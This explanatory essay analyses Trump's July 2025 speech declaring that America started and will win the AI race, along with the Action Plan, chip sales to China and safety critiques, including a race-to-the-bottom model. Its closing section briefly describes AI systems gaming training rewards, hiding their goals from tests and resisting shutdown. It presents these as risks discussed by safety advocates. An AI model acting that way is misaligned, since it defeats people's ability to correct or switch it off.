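# Trump's declaration that America started the AI race and "is going to win it"

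## What did Trump say, and in what setting?

On 23 July 2025, six months into his second term as US president, Donald Trump gave a speech about artificial intelligence (AI) at a summit in Washington called "Winning the AI Race". "America is the country that started the AI race," he said. Speaking as president, he added that he was there "to declare that America is going to win it." The White House released a policy document, the AI Action Plan, on the same day, and Trump signed three executive orders on AI at the end of his appearance.

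The AI race is a competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build or spread the most capable AI first. One of the orders Trump signed that day, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), commits the country to leading in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities" and to getting the rest of the world to adopt American AI technologies and standards. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

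An arms race is a more specific situation in which each side builds up because the other does, and both end up no safer than before, or less safe. The usual example is the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union. Unlike an ordinary race, an arms race may have no finish line, and a lead mostly gives the other side a reason to build more. Writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably. In his speech, Trump spoke of a "race" and a "competition" but did not use the phrase "arms race".

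American presidents had described AI in competitive terms before Trump's July speech. His 2019 order was titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and Joe Biden signed one called "Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" on 14 January 2025, days before leaving office. One of Trump's three July orders revoked Biden's, as the law firm Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025) notes. The language had already become stronger before July. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, a fact sheet on one of the July orders, the White House describes Trump's January 2025 order as meant to enhance "America's global AI dominance". Several countries can do well while one of them leads, but that is harder to say when one dominates, and harder still when one is declared the winner of a race. The July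 speech stated the existing idea of competition over AI in its bluntest form.

### The wording

There is little doubt about what Trump said. The White House posted a clip of the moment with both sentences in full in the caption. They appear at 17:41 in Roll Call's timed transcript, *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), and Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, has the same words. The official record is the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025), document DCPD-202500787. According to its notes, Trump spoke at 5:21 p.m. in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, and the Office of Communications released the transcript the next day.

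People who quote the declaration usually use an ellipsis to replace the words "And as president of the United States, I'm here today to declare that", which come between "started the AI race" and "America is going to win it". The NPR story in Michigan Public's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025) makes a different cut. It keeps Trump's words about declaring that America will win but omits his claim that America started the race.

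The usual shortened quotation keeps both claims, that America started the race and that it will win, but changes their force. On its own, "America is going to win it" is a forecast any commentator might make. With the omitted words restored, Trump is speaking as head of state and committing his government to an outcome. He made the commitment explicit about a minute later, when he said that American policy from that day on would be to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI. The omission therefore matters little to readers who have the whole passage, but those who have only the short version could mistake a promise for a prediction.

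Sources differ slightly on the lines around the declaration, but these differences don't affect the declaration itself. In both transcripts and an independent news report, GovCIO Media's *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure*, Trump describes a competition "to build and define" the technology. A summary by David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, has "build and refine". "Define" is better attested and also stronger, since whoever defines a technology sets the terms on which others use it, while refining it is only engineering. In a line about children living under foreign algorithms, Roll Call's transcript has "the algorithms of the adversaries" and Rev's has "the algorithms, the adversaries".

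### The summit and its hosts

The podcast *All-In* and the Hill and Valley Forum hosted the event. On *All-In*, four technology investors and entrepreneurs, Sacks, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Friedberg and Jason Calacanis, discuss business and politics. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too*, a Wall Street Journal article (Sayre and Simonetti, 2025), describes the forum as bipartisan. The forum's co-founder Jacob Helberg was then Trump's nominee for a senior post at the State Department. According to the announcement that Whom You Know (2025) reposted, Helberg was to moderate a conversation with cabinet members and other officials. A photograph in Axios' *Trump on AI* (2025) shows Trump at a podium bearing the presidential seal, in front of a backdrop with the names of both hosts.

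Sacks was the White House "AI and crypto czar", the president's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He had also organised the summit with his podcast co-hosts, an administration official told Bloomberg Law (*Trump to Outline AI Priorities in Speech Asserting US Edge*, 2025), and Trump thanked him for this from the stage. A New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), found that *All-In* was at first to host the forum alone, and that it had asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events. Two people with knowledge of the episode told the Times that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in to stop the podcast from being the sole host.

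The audience was friendly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* lists the secretaries of the interior, commerce and energy among those present, along with Senator Ted Cruz and the heads of two chipmakers, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD. In *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025), who reported from the room for Fortune, called the day a victory lap for the "accelerationists", people who want AI developed and deployed as fast as possible and who regard most regulation as a harmful obstacle. She noted that the people who had worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden were now largely out of step with policy. Trump was talking to the companies he expected to win the race, and much of the speech consists of promises to them about permits, electricity and lawsuits.

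The speech was also his first major one on AI since returning to office, according to NYSE's *Winning the AI Race*. That gives the declaration more weight than a stray remark at a rally, even though he improvised much of the delivery.

### The argument of the speech

Trump spoke for sixteen minutes before turning to AI. He talked about a trade deal with Japan, thanked officials by name, and told a story about wanting to break up Nvidia before he had ever heard of the company. He then called AI one of the most important technological revolutions in history but complained about its name. "I don't like anything that's artificial," he said, and added that he was serious about wanting a new name. In September 2026 he signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term, Compton (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super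 Intelligence'*.

Trump first presented the race as a necessity. "Whether we like it or not," he said, the country was "suddenly engaged in a fast paced competition" over a technology that would settle much about the future of civilization. His claim, less than half a minute later, that America started the race fits poorly with this, and even less well with his remark soon afterwards that AI "just popped out of the air". The link is probably Silicon Valley. Just before the declaration, Trump said "because of the genius and creativity of Silicon Valley", apparently beginning a sentence that he interrupted to praise the place further. If so, he meant that American companies began the race and that the government then found itself in it.

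Trump then said America would win "because we will not allow any foreign nation to beat us", and that American children would not live on a planet run by adversaries' algorithms, "advancing values and interests contrary to our own". The second remark expresses a fear about whose values an AI system carries once people everywhere depend on it, and doesn't address the possibility that its own makers cannot control it.

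Trump immediately softened the point. "We don't want to have contrary interests," he said. "We want to get along." He named China among the countries with which the United States was getting along "very well", said he had a lot of respect for President Xi Jinping, and added that "we'll see how it all works out". Earlier in the speech he had mentioned a trade deal with China that was close to completion. He did not explain how this friendliness toward the main competitor fit with his promise to beat every foreign nation. One possible reading is that the race is a commercial rivalry between countries that keep trading. His mention of "adversaries" a few seconds earlier and his inclusion of "warfare and national defense" among the fields that AI would transform count against that reading.

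He also said the United States was leading China in AI "very, very substantially", and later that "we're way ahead and we want to stay that way." He made the first remark in an argument about copyright, saying that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every book and article their systems learn from, because China did not make its own developers pay. He argued against leaving regulation to the fifty states too, since companies would have to obey whichever state was strictest. In both cases he used the race as a reason to remove a domestic constraint, even though he said the country was far ahead.

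Trump spoke briefly about AI's dangers, in the part of the speech most relevant to AI safety. He granted that the technology brings the potential "for peril as well as for progress", but said its daunting power was "not going to be a reason for retreat from this new frontier". He considered it all the more reason to make sure that AI is "pioneered first and best". His argument assumes, without saying so, that a dangerous technology is safer when Americans build it first. That assumption holds if the main danger lies in who owns the most powerful systems, but it is much weaker if the danger comes from the systems themselves or from building them hastily, because building them first does not remove that danger.

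Trump warned against stopping the industry, which he called "a beautiful baby that's born", with "foolish rules and even stupid rules". He then said that there should be rules, but that "they have to be smart". Near the end he again allowed for "sensible, smart regulation". He did not say what a smart rule would require of a company that builds frontier AI, so his remarks leave room for safety requirements without committing him to any.

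Trump said that winning would test the country's abilities in a way "unlike anything since the dawn of the space age". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took up the comparison the following month in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025). He told ministers from around the Pacific that Sacks had called Trump's address the most significant technology speech since John F. Kennedy told Americans they would go to the Moon, and said he thought history would prove Sacks right. Trump was less sure of the stakes. He said people kept telling him that AI would dominate every industry, and "I don't know if that's true", though a lot of very brilliant people believed it.

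Trump's remarks about electricity, which AI data centres consume in enormous quantities, most plainly followed the logic of an arms race, in which each side builds up because the other does. By his figures, China had added eleven times as much generating capacity as the United States in Biden's last year, and it was now building 57 large coal-fired power plants. "We have to compete," he said. "We have to win." He said America would add "at least as much electric capacity as China".

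About forty minutes in, Trump turned to exports and made his strongest statement about the consequences of losing. He said the Biden administration's limits on selling AI technology abroad had driven even friendly countries "into the arms of China". His own government would keep the protections that national security required, but he said the greatest threat was to "forfeit the race" and push America's partners towards rivals' technology. In context, this is a warning about market share, because foreign customers will buy Chinese technology if American companies may not sell to them. But he followed it with "That could be the end", so he clearly thought the stakes went beyond sales.

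He then accused Biden of having had "a plan to lose the AI race", and closed by telling the executives that "the race has just begun and you're going to win it." House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar claim in a keynote to the Hill and Valley Forum, which his office published under the heading "America Will Win the AI Race". He said Congress had "to move at the speed that victory demands", according to his office's *Speaker Johnson*.

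## Did America start the race, and what would winning it mean?

Trump's statement that America started the AI race could mean that Americans founded the research field, that an American company set off the commercial contest over large AI models, or that the American government was the first to declare a national race. Americans have a good claim to having founded the field and a very good claim to having started the commercial contest. China's government has the better claim to having declared a national race first.

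Histories of AI usually begin with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the funding proposal the year before. But the field was never purely American. Alan Turing had written about machine intelligence in Britain in 1950, and today's methods draw heavily on work done in Canada. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. They used chips from Nvidia, a Californian company, which then shifted its investment towards AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

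Trump probably meant the commercial race, which has a clearer starting date. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced a rival about ten weeks later, and the Chinese search company Baidu presented its own in March 2023.

Governments had competed over AI before. Japan began a ten-year project to build intelligent computers in 1982, and the Pentagon responded with its own programme in 1983, but both faded. The present national race is easier to trace to Beijing. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to catch up with the world's best in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Obama administration had published a research strategy in 2016, but it set no deadline for leading the world. Trump's 2019 order, which the White House describes as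 the first executive order on AI, came a year and a half after the Chinese plan. In a tribute that the White House collected for its own Action Plan, the lobby group American Edge Project notes that China "has had a national plan for global AI leadership since 2017".

### What the Action Plan counts as winning

The first page of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means the chips, data centres, models and applications, along with everyone who builds on them. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the plan, compare this to winning the space race. The comparison is a poor fit, because a country can lose its lead in ecosystem size, whereas nobody could undo the Moon landing. They also want America to have the most powerful AI systems, which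 is a separate goal. Kratsios combined the two in Korea that August, when he said the aim was to stay the leader in pioneering AI and to be the "global partner of choice".

The plan has three pillars and more than 90 recommended actions, most of which ask federal agencies to study, fund, publish or convene something:

- **Innovation.** Agencies should look for regulations to repeal and limit AI funding to states whose rules might make it less effective. They should also support open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and encourage a "try-first" culture in slow-moving sectors such as healthcare.
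- **Infrastructure.** This pillar would exempt many data centres from environmental review, open federal land to them, keep existing power plants running and train more electricians.
- **International diplomacy and security.** The government should export American AI to allies, resist Chinese influence in standards bodies and enforce export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad) more strictly.

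The plan has more about safety than Trump's speech. On interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, the White House concedes that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It recommends a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a hackathon that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as crowdsourced testing for vulnerabilities. The Institute for Law & AI judged the interpretability measures likely to be useful for the security of frontier AI. The White House justifies them mostly on military grounds, arguing that unpredictable AI is hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan does not discuss people losing control of an AI system or mention superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

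The plan asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to test whether frontier models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The centre would do this "in partnership with" the developers, and the plan doesn't oblige any company to hand over a model. The White House justifies even this testing in terms of the race, saying that the dangers in American models preview what adversaries will soon have.

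The biosecurity measures are firmer. Any institution that takes federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers who screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than take institutions at their word. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, summed up the plan as more oversight with "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations". That is a fair description, with DNA screening as the main exception.

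### What Trump signed, and who applauded

On stage Trump named a different set of pillars: infrastructure, exports and an end to "woke" AI, meaning AI with a left-wing bias. His list matches the orders he was about to sign more closely than it matches the plan. Exports are only one part of the plan's third pillar, and ideological bias takes up less than a page of the first. He left out research, AI adoption, model testing and tighter export controls, which are all in the plan.

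He signed three orders:

- **Data centres.** Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* in the Federal Register (2025), tells agencies to speed up permits and to offer projects loans, grants, tax incentives and advance agreements to buy their output, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*.
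- **Exports.** The commerce secretary must set up a programme that selects "full-stack" packages, from hardware and models to finished applications, and helps to sell them abroad with federal loans, guarantees and technical assistance. The packages still have to comply with export controls.
- **"Woke" AI.** AI models that the government uses must show "truthfulness and ideological neutrality", as the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World reported. The order covers what federal agencies buy and leaves companies free to sell other models to the public.

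The federal money in the data-centre order is slightly at odds with the speech, in which Trump said that private companies could and should make virtually all of the investment. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by ABC News, and that spending was expected to rise a further 75% in 2026.

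*Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a press release of quotations chosen by the White House, shows industry welcoming the plan. Amazon, IBM, Palantir and the soft-drinks lobby all praised it. Joel Kaplan of Meta said Trump's leadership would help "keep our foot on the gas". The Oil and Gas Workers Association was pleased because data centres need natural gas ("Demand = Drilling"). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, liked the infrastructure and testing measures but added that it looked forward to "maintaining strong export controls" and to appropriate attention to catastrophic risks. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, praised Trump personally. The plan pleased both Anthropic and Nvidia despite their different positions on exports, so it had not settled what winning meant.

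### Five possible finishing lines

People who talk about winning the AI race may have any of at least five outcomes in mind, and these call for different policies.

| Finishing line | What it mainly calls for | Advanced chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| The best models | Research, talent, protection against theft | Withhold |
| The most computing power and electricity | Permits, power plants, chip factories | Withhold while chips are scarce |
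| The largest share of the world market | Exports, low prices, open models | Sell |
| Military advantage | Fast adoption by the armed forces, secure data centres | Withhold |
| The first superintelligence | Concentrating chips in a few projects, secrecy, research on control | Withhold |

The Action Plan contains measures for the first four. For the armed forces, for example, it recommends agreements that would give the Pentagon priority use of commercial computing power in a national emergency. Some of these goals support each other, since more electricity helps with nearly all of them, but others conflict. The White House wants American open-weight models to become world standards because of their "geostrategic value", and it also wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. Anyone in China can download an open-weight model, so each release that wins users abroad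 also gives a rival a model to build on.

Superintelligence differs from the other goals because the first to build it might stay ahead permanently, if the system could keep improving itself faster than anyone else could catch up. A lead of a few months would then be worth almost any loss of sales. Safety advocates reply that nobody wins that race if people lose control of the system. A few months' lead matters much less for market share than price, reliability and how hard it is for customers to switch.

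### Chip sales to China

These goals conflict most plainly over the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. The case for selling is about market share. A Chinese company that uses Nvidia's chips pays Nvidia, writes software to suit them, and gives less business to Chinese chipmakers that are trying to catch up. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the restrictions help the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon in a way that subsidies never could. He writes for investors and is concerned with Nvidia's business.

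The case for withholding chips is that developers need enormous numbers of advanced ones to train and run the best models, so selling them to a Chinese company directly adds to what it can build. The Action Plan supports withholding them from China. It calls denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security", and it reserves exports for countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". Selling to friends and withholding from rivals was a consistent position, but the administration's own decisions soon made it less clear.

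The controls date from 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration also halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. Three months later it let Nvidia resume those sales, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That same month, the White House published a plan to deny computing power to adversaries, of which China is the main one.

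In October 2025 Trump met Xi in South Korea. He said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced line. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. A Commerce Department rule put this into effect in January 2026, allowing officials to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions. Nvidia owed the 25% as a tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, passed through the United States on their way to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

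The administration loosened some chip restrictions but also closed a loophole. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best Nvidia chips had been renting time on them in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes a rule that stopped this in 2026. Together, the decisions look like an attempt to sell China older chips for revenue and influence while keeping the newest ones for a lead in capability.

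Beijing then declined many of the chips on offer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China's government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The government wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Several of the biggest had each received only about 10,000 of the chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to start again.

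The American government has not withdrawn its permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a few days later that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). On 3 December, senators questioned Huang, by then back as chief executive, about chips smuggled into China.

This outcome weakens the market-share argument. Selling chips to make China dependent works only if China accepts the dependence, and its government saw the danger and limited imports. The sales earned Nvidia some money and gave Chinese developers some extra computing power, but they do not seem to have given America lasting influence. A defender of the sales could answer that Beijing already distrusted the supply because of years of American restrictions. This is probably true, but that distrust would be hard to undo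 now.

### Is America leading?

Trump repeated his claim on 23 July 2026, the first anniversary of the speech, saying "We're leading China by a lot," according to a transcript that Senate Democrats published. Whether he was right depends on what counts as winning.

Trump was right that America leads in models, though "by a lot" is generous. The strongest publicly available models at the end of 2026 are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The best open-weight models are Chinese, which matters for market share because customers anywhere can run them without an American supplier.

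The American lead is larger in chips. The United States still decides who may buy the most advanced ones, and the H200s that Chinese companies wanted in 2026 were already a generation behind Blackwell. This lead depends partly on allies, since TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the chips.

China is far ahead in electricity. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal put China's generating capacity at 3.75 terawatts, more than double America's, and called this China's "Ace to play", as Fox News reported. Trump responded on social media that America was leading the world in AI "BY FAR". Both can be true, because generating capacity is an input to AI, not a measure of its quality. But Trump himself treats electricity as the bottleneck. In July 2026 he claimed the lead and, in the same sentence, told companies they would need at least double the electricity the country now has.

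Trump's claim that China added eleven times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024 is roughly right. He had used the same figure the week before at a summit in Pennsylvania, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's 'destiny' is to dominate every industry*. China's capacity grew by about 430 gigawatts in 2024, according to its energy regulator, while the US Energy Information Administration counted 48.6 gigawatts of new large-scale American capacity, which makes the ratio about nine to one. Subtracting the American plants that closed brings the ratio closer to Trump's number. Adding American rooftop solar panels lowers it again, and the Chinese total already includes China's own.

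The comparison overstates the difference in usable power, since most of what China added was solar and wind, which produce far less over a year than they would at full capacity. Trump's promise to keep up was still ambitious, because matching China's 2024 additions would mean expanding American generating capacity by about a third in a single year.

### What China's government is racing for

A few months' lead in models could be decisive if China is trying to build superintelligence first. But if it mainly wants AI in its factories, hospitals and government offices, the two countries are partly racing toward different goals.

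Most of the public evidence suggests that China is prioritizing adoption. The 2017 plan measures success largely by the size of China's AI industry, with a target of more than 1 trillion yuan (roughly $150 billion) for the core industry by 2030. Xi told the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August, a month after Trump's speech, the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy has no comparable target for building superintelligence.

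The chips in Hong Kong are stronger evidence than any of these documents, because turning them away deprived Chinese companies of computing power they needed. A government that believed the race to superintelligence would be decided in the next few years would have little reason to leave 600,000 powerful chips in storage. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it expects a long competition and cares more about having its own supply at the end of it. Another possible explanation is that Chinese officials overestimate how soon domestic chips will fill the gap.

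Some Chinese companies do have the larger goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, has said that his company aims for AI as capable as people in all areas, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. The government could adopt their goal later, or fund a secret project to pursue it. But the Action Plan puts more weight on building, selling and using AI than on reaching superintelligence, so on the published evidence the two governments want fairly similar things, and racing to superintelligence is mainly an ambition of companies in both countries.

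## Why do safety advocates object, and what do defenders of the race answer?

Most of the criticism in July 2025 had little to do with people losing control of AI. On 22 July, the day before Trump's speech, more than 90 organisations, including labour unions, environmental justice groups and consumer groups, launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan". They called the administration's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry", according to the AI Now Institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*. The directors of AI Now, a research group that helped organise the statement, said the White House was promoting "AI that's used on us, not by us".

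Other groups had narrower complaints about who benefits and who is harmed within the United States, which would apply even if China had no AI industry. *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, accused the administration of ignoring harms to people and the environment. It also objected to the threat to withhold money from states that regulate AI, since the Senate had just voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The ACLU warned of biased and erroneous AI tools, and the Economic Security Project's *Trump’s New AI Action Plan bullies states from regulating AI* (2025) predicted "higher costs and corporate consolidation".

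People who worry mainly about AI safety were milder, partly because they had expected worse. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, in the newsletter Transformer, called the plan "fine" after "rock bottom" expectations. Brad Carson of ARI found it "cautiously promising", and Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, praised parts of it. The institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), sent that March, had proposed a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control and a mandatory off-switch for all advanced AI. The White House adopted neither. Safety advocates could accept most of the plan's measures, but they objected more to its premise that the country should be racing at all.

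### A race to the bottom on safety

Testing an AI system takes time, so a developer that fears coming second has a reason to test less. If its rivals think the same way, each cuts precautions to avoid falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this worry into a small mathematical model.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much it minds a rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is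 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below s − D, which gives it almost an s − D chance of success. If it doesn't undercut the leader, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that outcome at s(1 − e). The second team gains by undercutting when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. So the leader can choose safety of at most D/e, capped at 1, without giving its rival a reason to undercut it.

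| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1 and the leader tries for a safety level of 0.5. The second team can win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it prefers a 30% chance of success to a defeat it values at zero. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the second team can't get ahead even by dropping all precautions. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can stay at 0.5, because the second team values letting the leader win at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, at least as much as it could get by cutting its own safety to win.

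Hostility therefore raises the danger, and a larger lead lowers it. Safety advocates usually emphasize the danger of hostility, but the benefit of a larger lead is a respectable argument for trying to get further ahead.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding competitors usually raises the risk, and that knowing the teams' capabilities can too. If two fully hostile teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average risk of 50% when neither team knows either one's capability, and 67% when both teams know both. With five fully informed teams, the risk is 83%. A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, qualifies this result. It finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may start cutting corners when they learn they are close. On that logic, a country that is "way ahead", as Trump said America was, has more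 room to take precautions than one in a close race.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements they left out, such as fuzzy information, unequal enmities and a race that unfolds over time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points to their assumption that a disaster hurts every team equally. In the model, precautions make the winner's AI more likely to work but always slow a team down. The model leaves out customers who prefer reliable products, laws that require tests and safety research that rivals could share. Its most important limitation for Trump's policy is that the lead is fixed, so nobody can lengthen it by racing harder or shorten it by provoking the other side into doing the same.

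In the unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that companies would end up at very low levels of safety, because they all have better options, such as agreeing to publish their safety research or to draw lots to decide who drops out. This is a good reply for two companies under the same courts, but it helps less with the United States and China, since neither country can make the other keep such an agreement.

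Defenders of the race answer more directly that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*: "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver." He argued that the leader could use part of that lead for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and that Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In the model, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 between fully hostile teams cuts the risk from 80% to 60%, which supports his argument up to a point.

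But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Aschenbrenner assumed a government that would want to do this, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. This is the weakest point in the safety case for racing, because someone who thinks every delay helps China will never decide that it is time to slow down.

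### Does race talk create the race?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated talk of a race as a danger separate from the race. They warned that either could increase the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later essay, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and his co-authors quote as calling the story of China racing towards superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

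In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) explain how the fictional race could become real. When one country invests heavily in AI to protect itself, the other may see a threat and invest in return. The first country then takes this response as proof that it was right to worry. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, and it can arise even if neither side intends aggression.

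An AI conference was under way in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* includes this account from Samm Sacks, an American researcher who attended. One person's remark is suggestive evidence at best.

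The evidence that American companies have found the race useful is much better. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks.) One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a Californian bill on safety testing by warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

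A sales pitch can still be true, and the rivalry has causes other than talk. Transformer itself traces American fears of losing an AI race to the plan China published in 2017. Events in China also count against the strong version of the argument, that race talk reliably creates races. If it did, years of it should have pushed Beijing into a crash programme to build superintelligence. But Beijing's published policy is still mostly about adoption, and in 2026 it kept out powerful American chips that its own companies wanted.

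This only partly helps the defenders, because it also means there is little sign of the opponent they describe, a Chinese state racing to build superintelligence. China could still change course, as Rendall and his co-authors warn. So far, race talk has had its clearest effect in the United States, where it gives opponents of AI regulation an argument against almost any rule.

### Can anyone win if the winner loses control?

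Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, calls the contest to build superintelligence a "suicide race". He means that if people can't control the system, it makes no difference which country builds it.

The worry starts with training, in which developers reward an AI system for behaviour that stands in for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in tests, so passing the tests doesn't reveal which goal a system has. A superintelligent system with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it could not pursue the goal afterwards. This would be true even if it hated no one and was not conscious. The likelihood of all this is uncertain, and Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident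 either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

Some defenders of the race reject the premise that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". But estimates of when AGI will arrive have been getting shorter, and many researchers now expect it within a decade. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accepted the danger of military AI but argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

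Defenders of the race have a better reply: even if everything Tegmark says is true, America would not escape a disaster by stopping if China went on to cause one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model of this problem. Because the catastrophe would fall on everyone and the winner's advantage is large, the players in the model deploy as if there were no risk, however great it is. The paper treats this as a trap, but it also explains why appealing to one side's fear of disaster may not slow the race.

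David Sacks made a similar point in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. He said that Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to report basic safety information, "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

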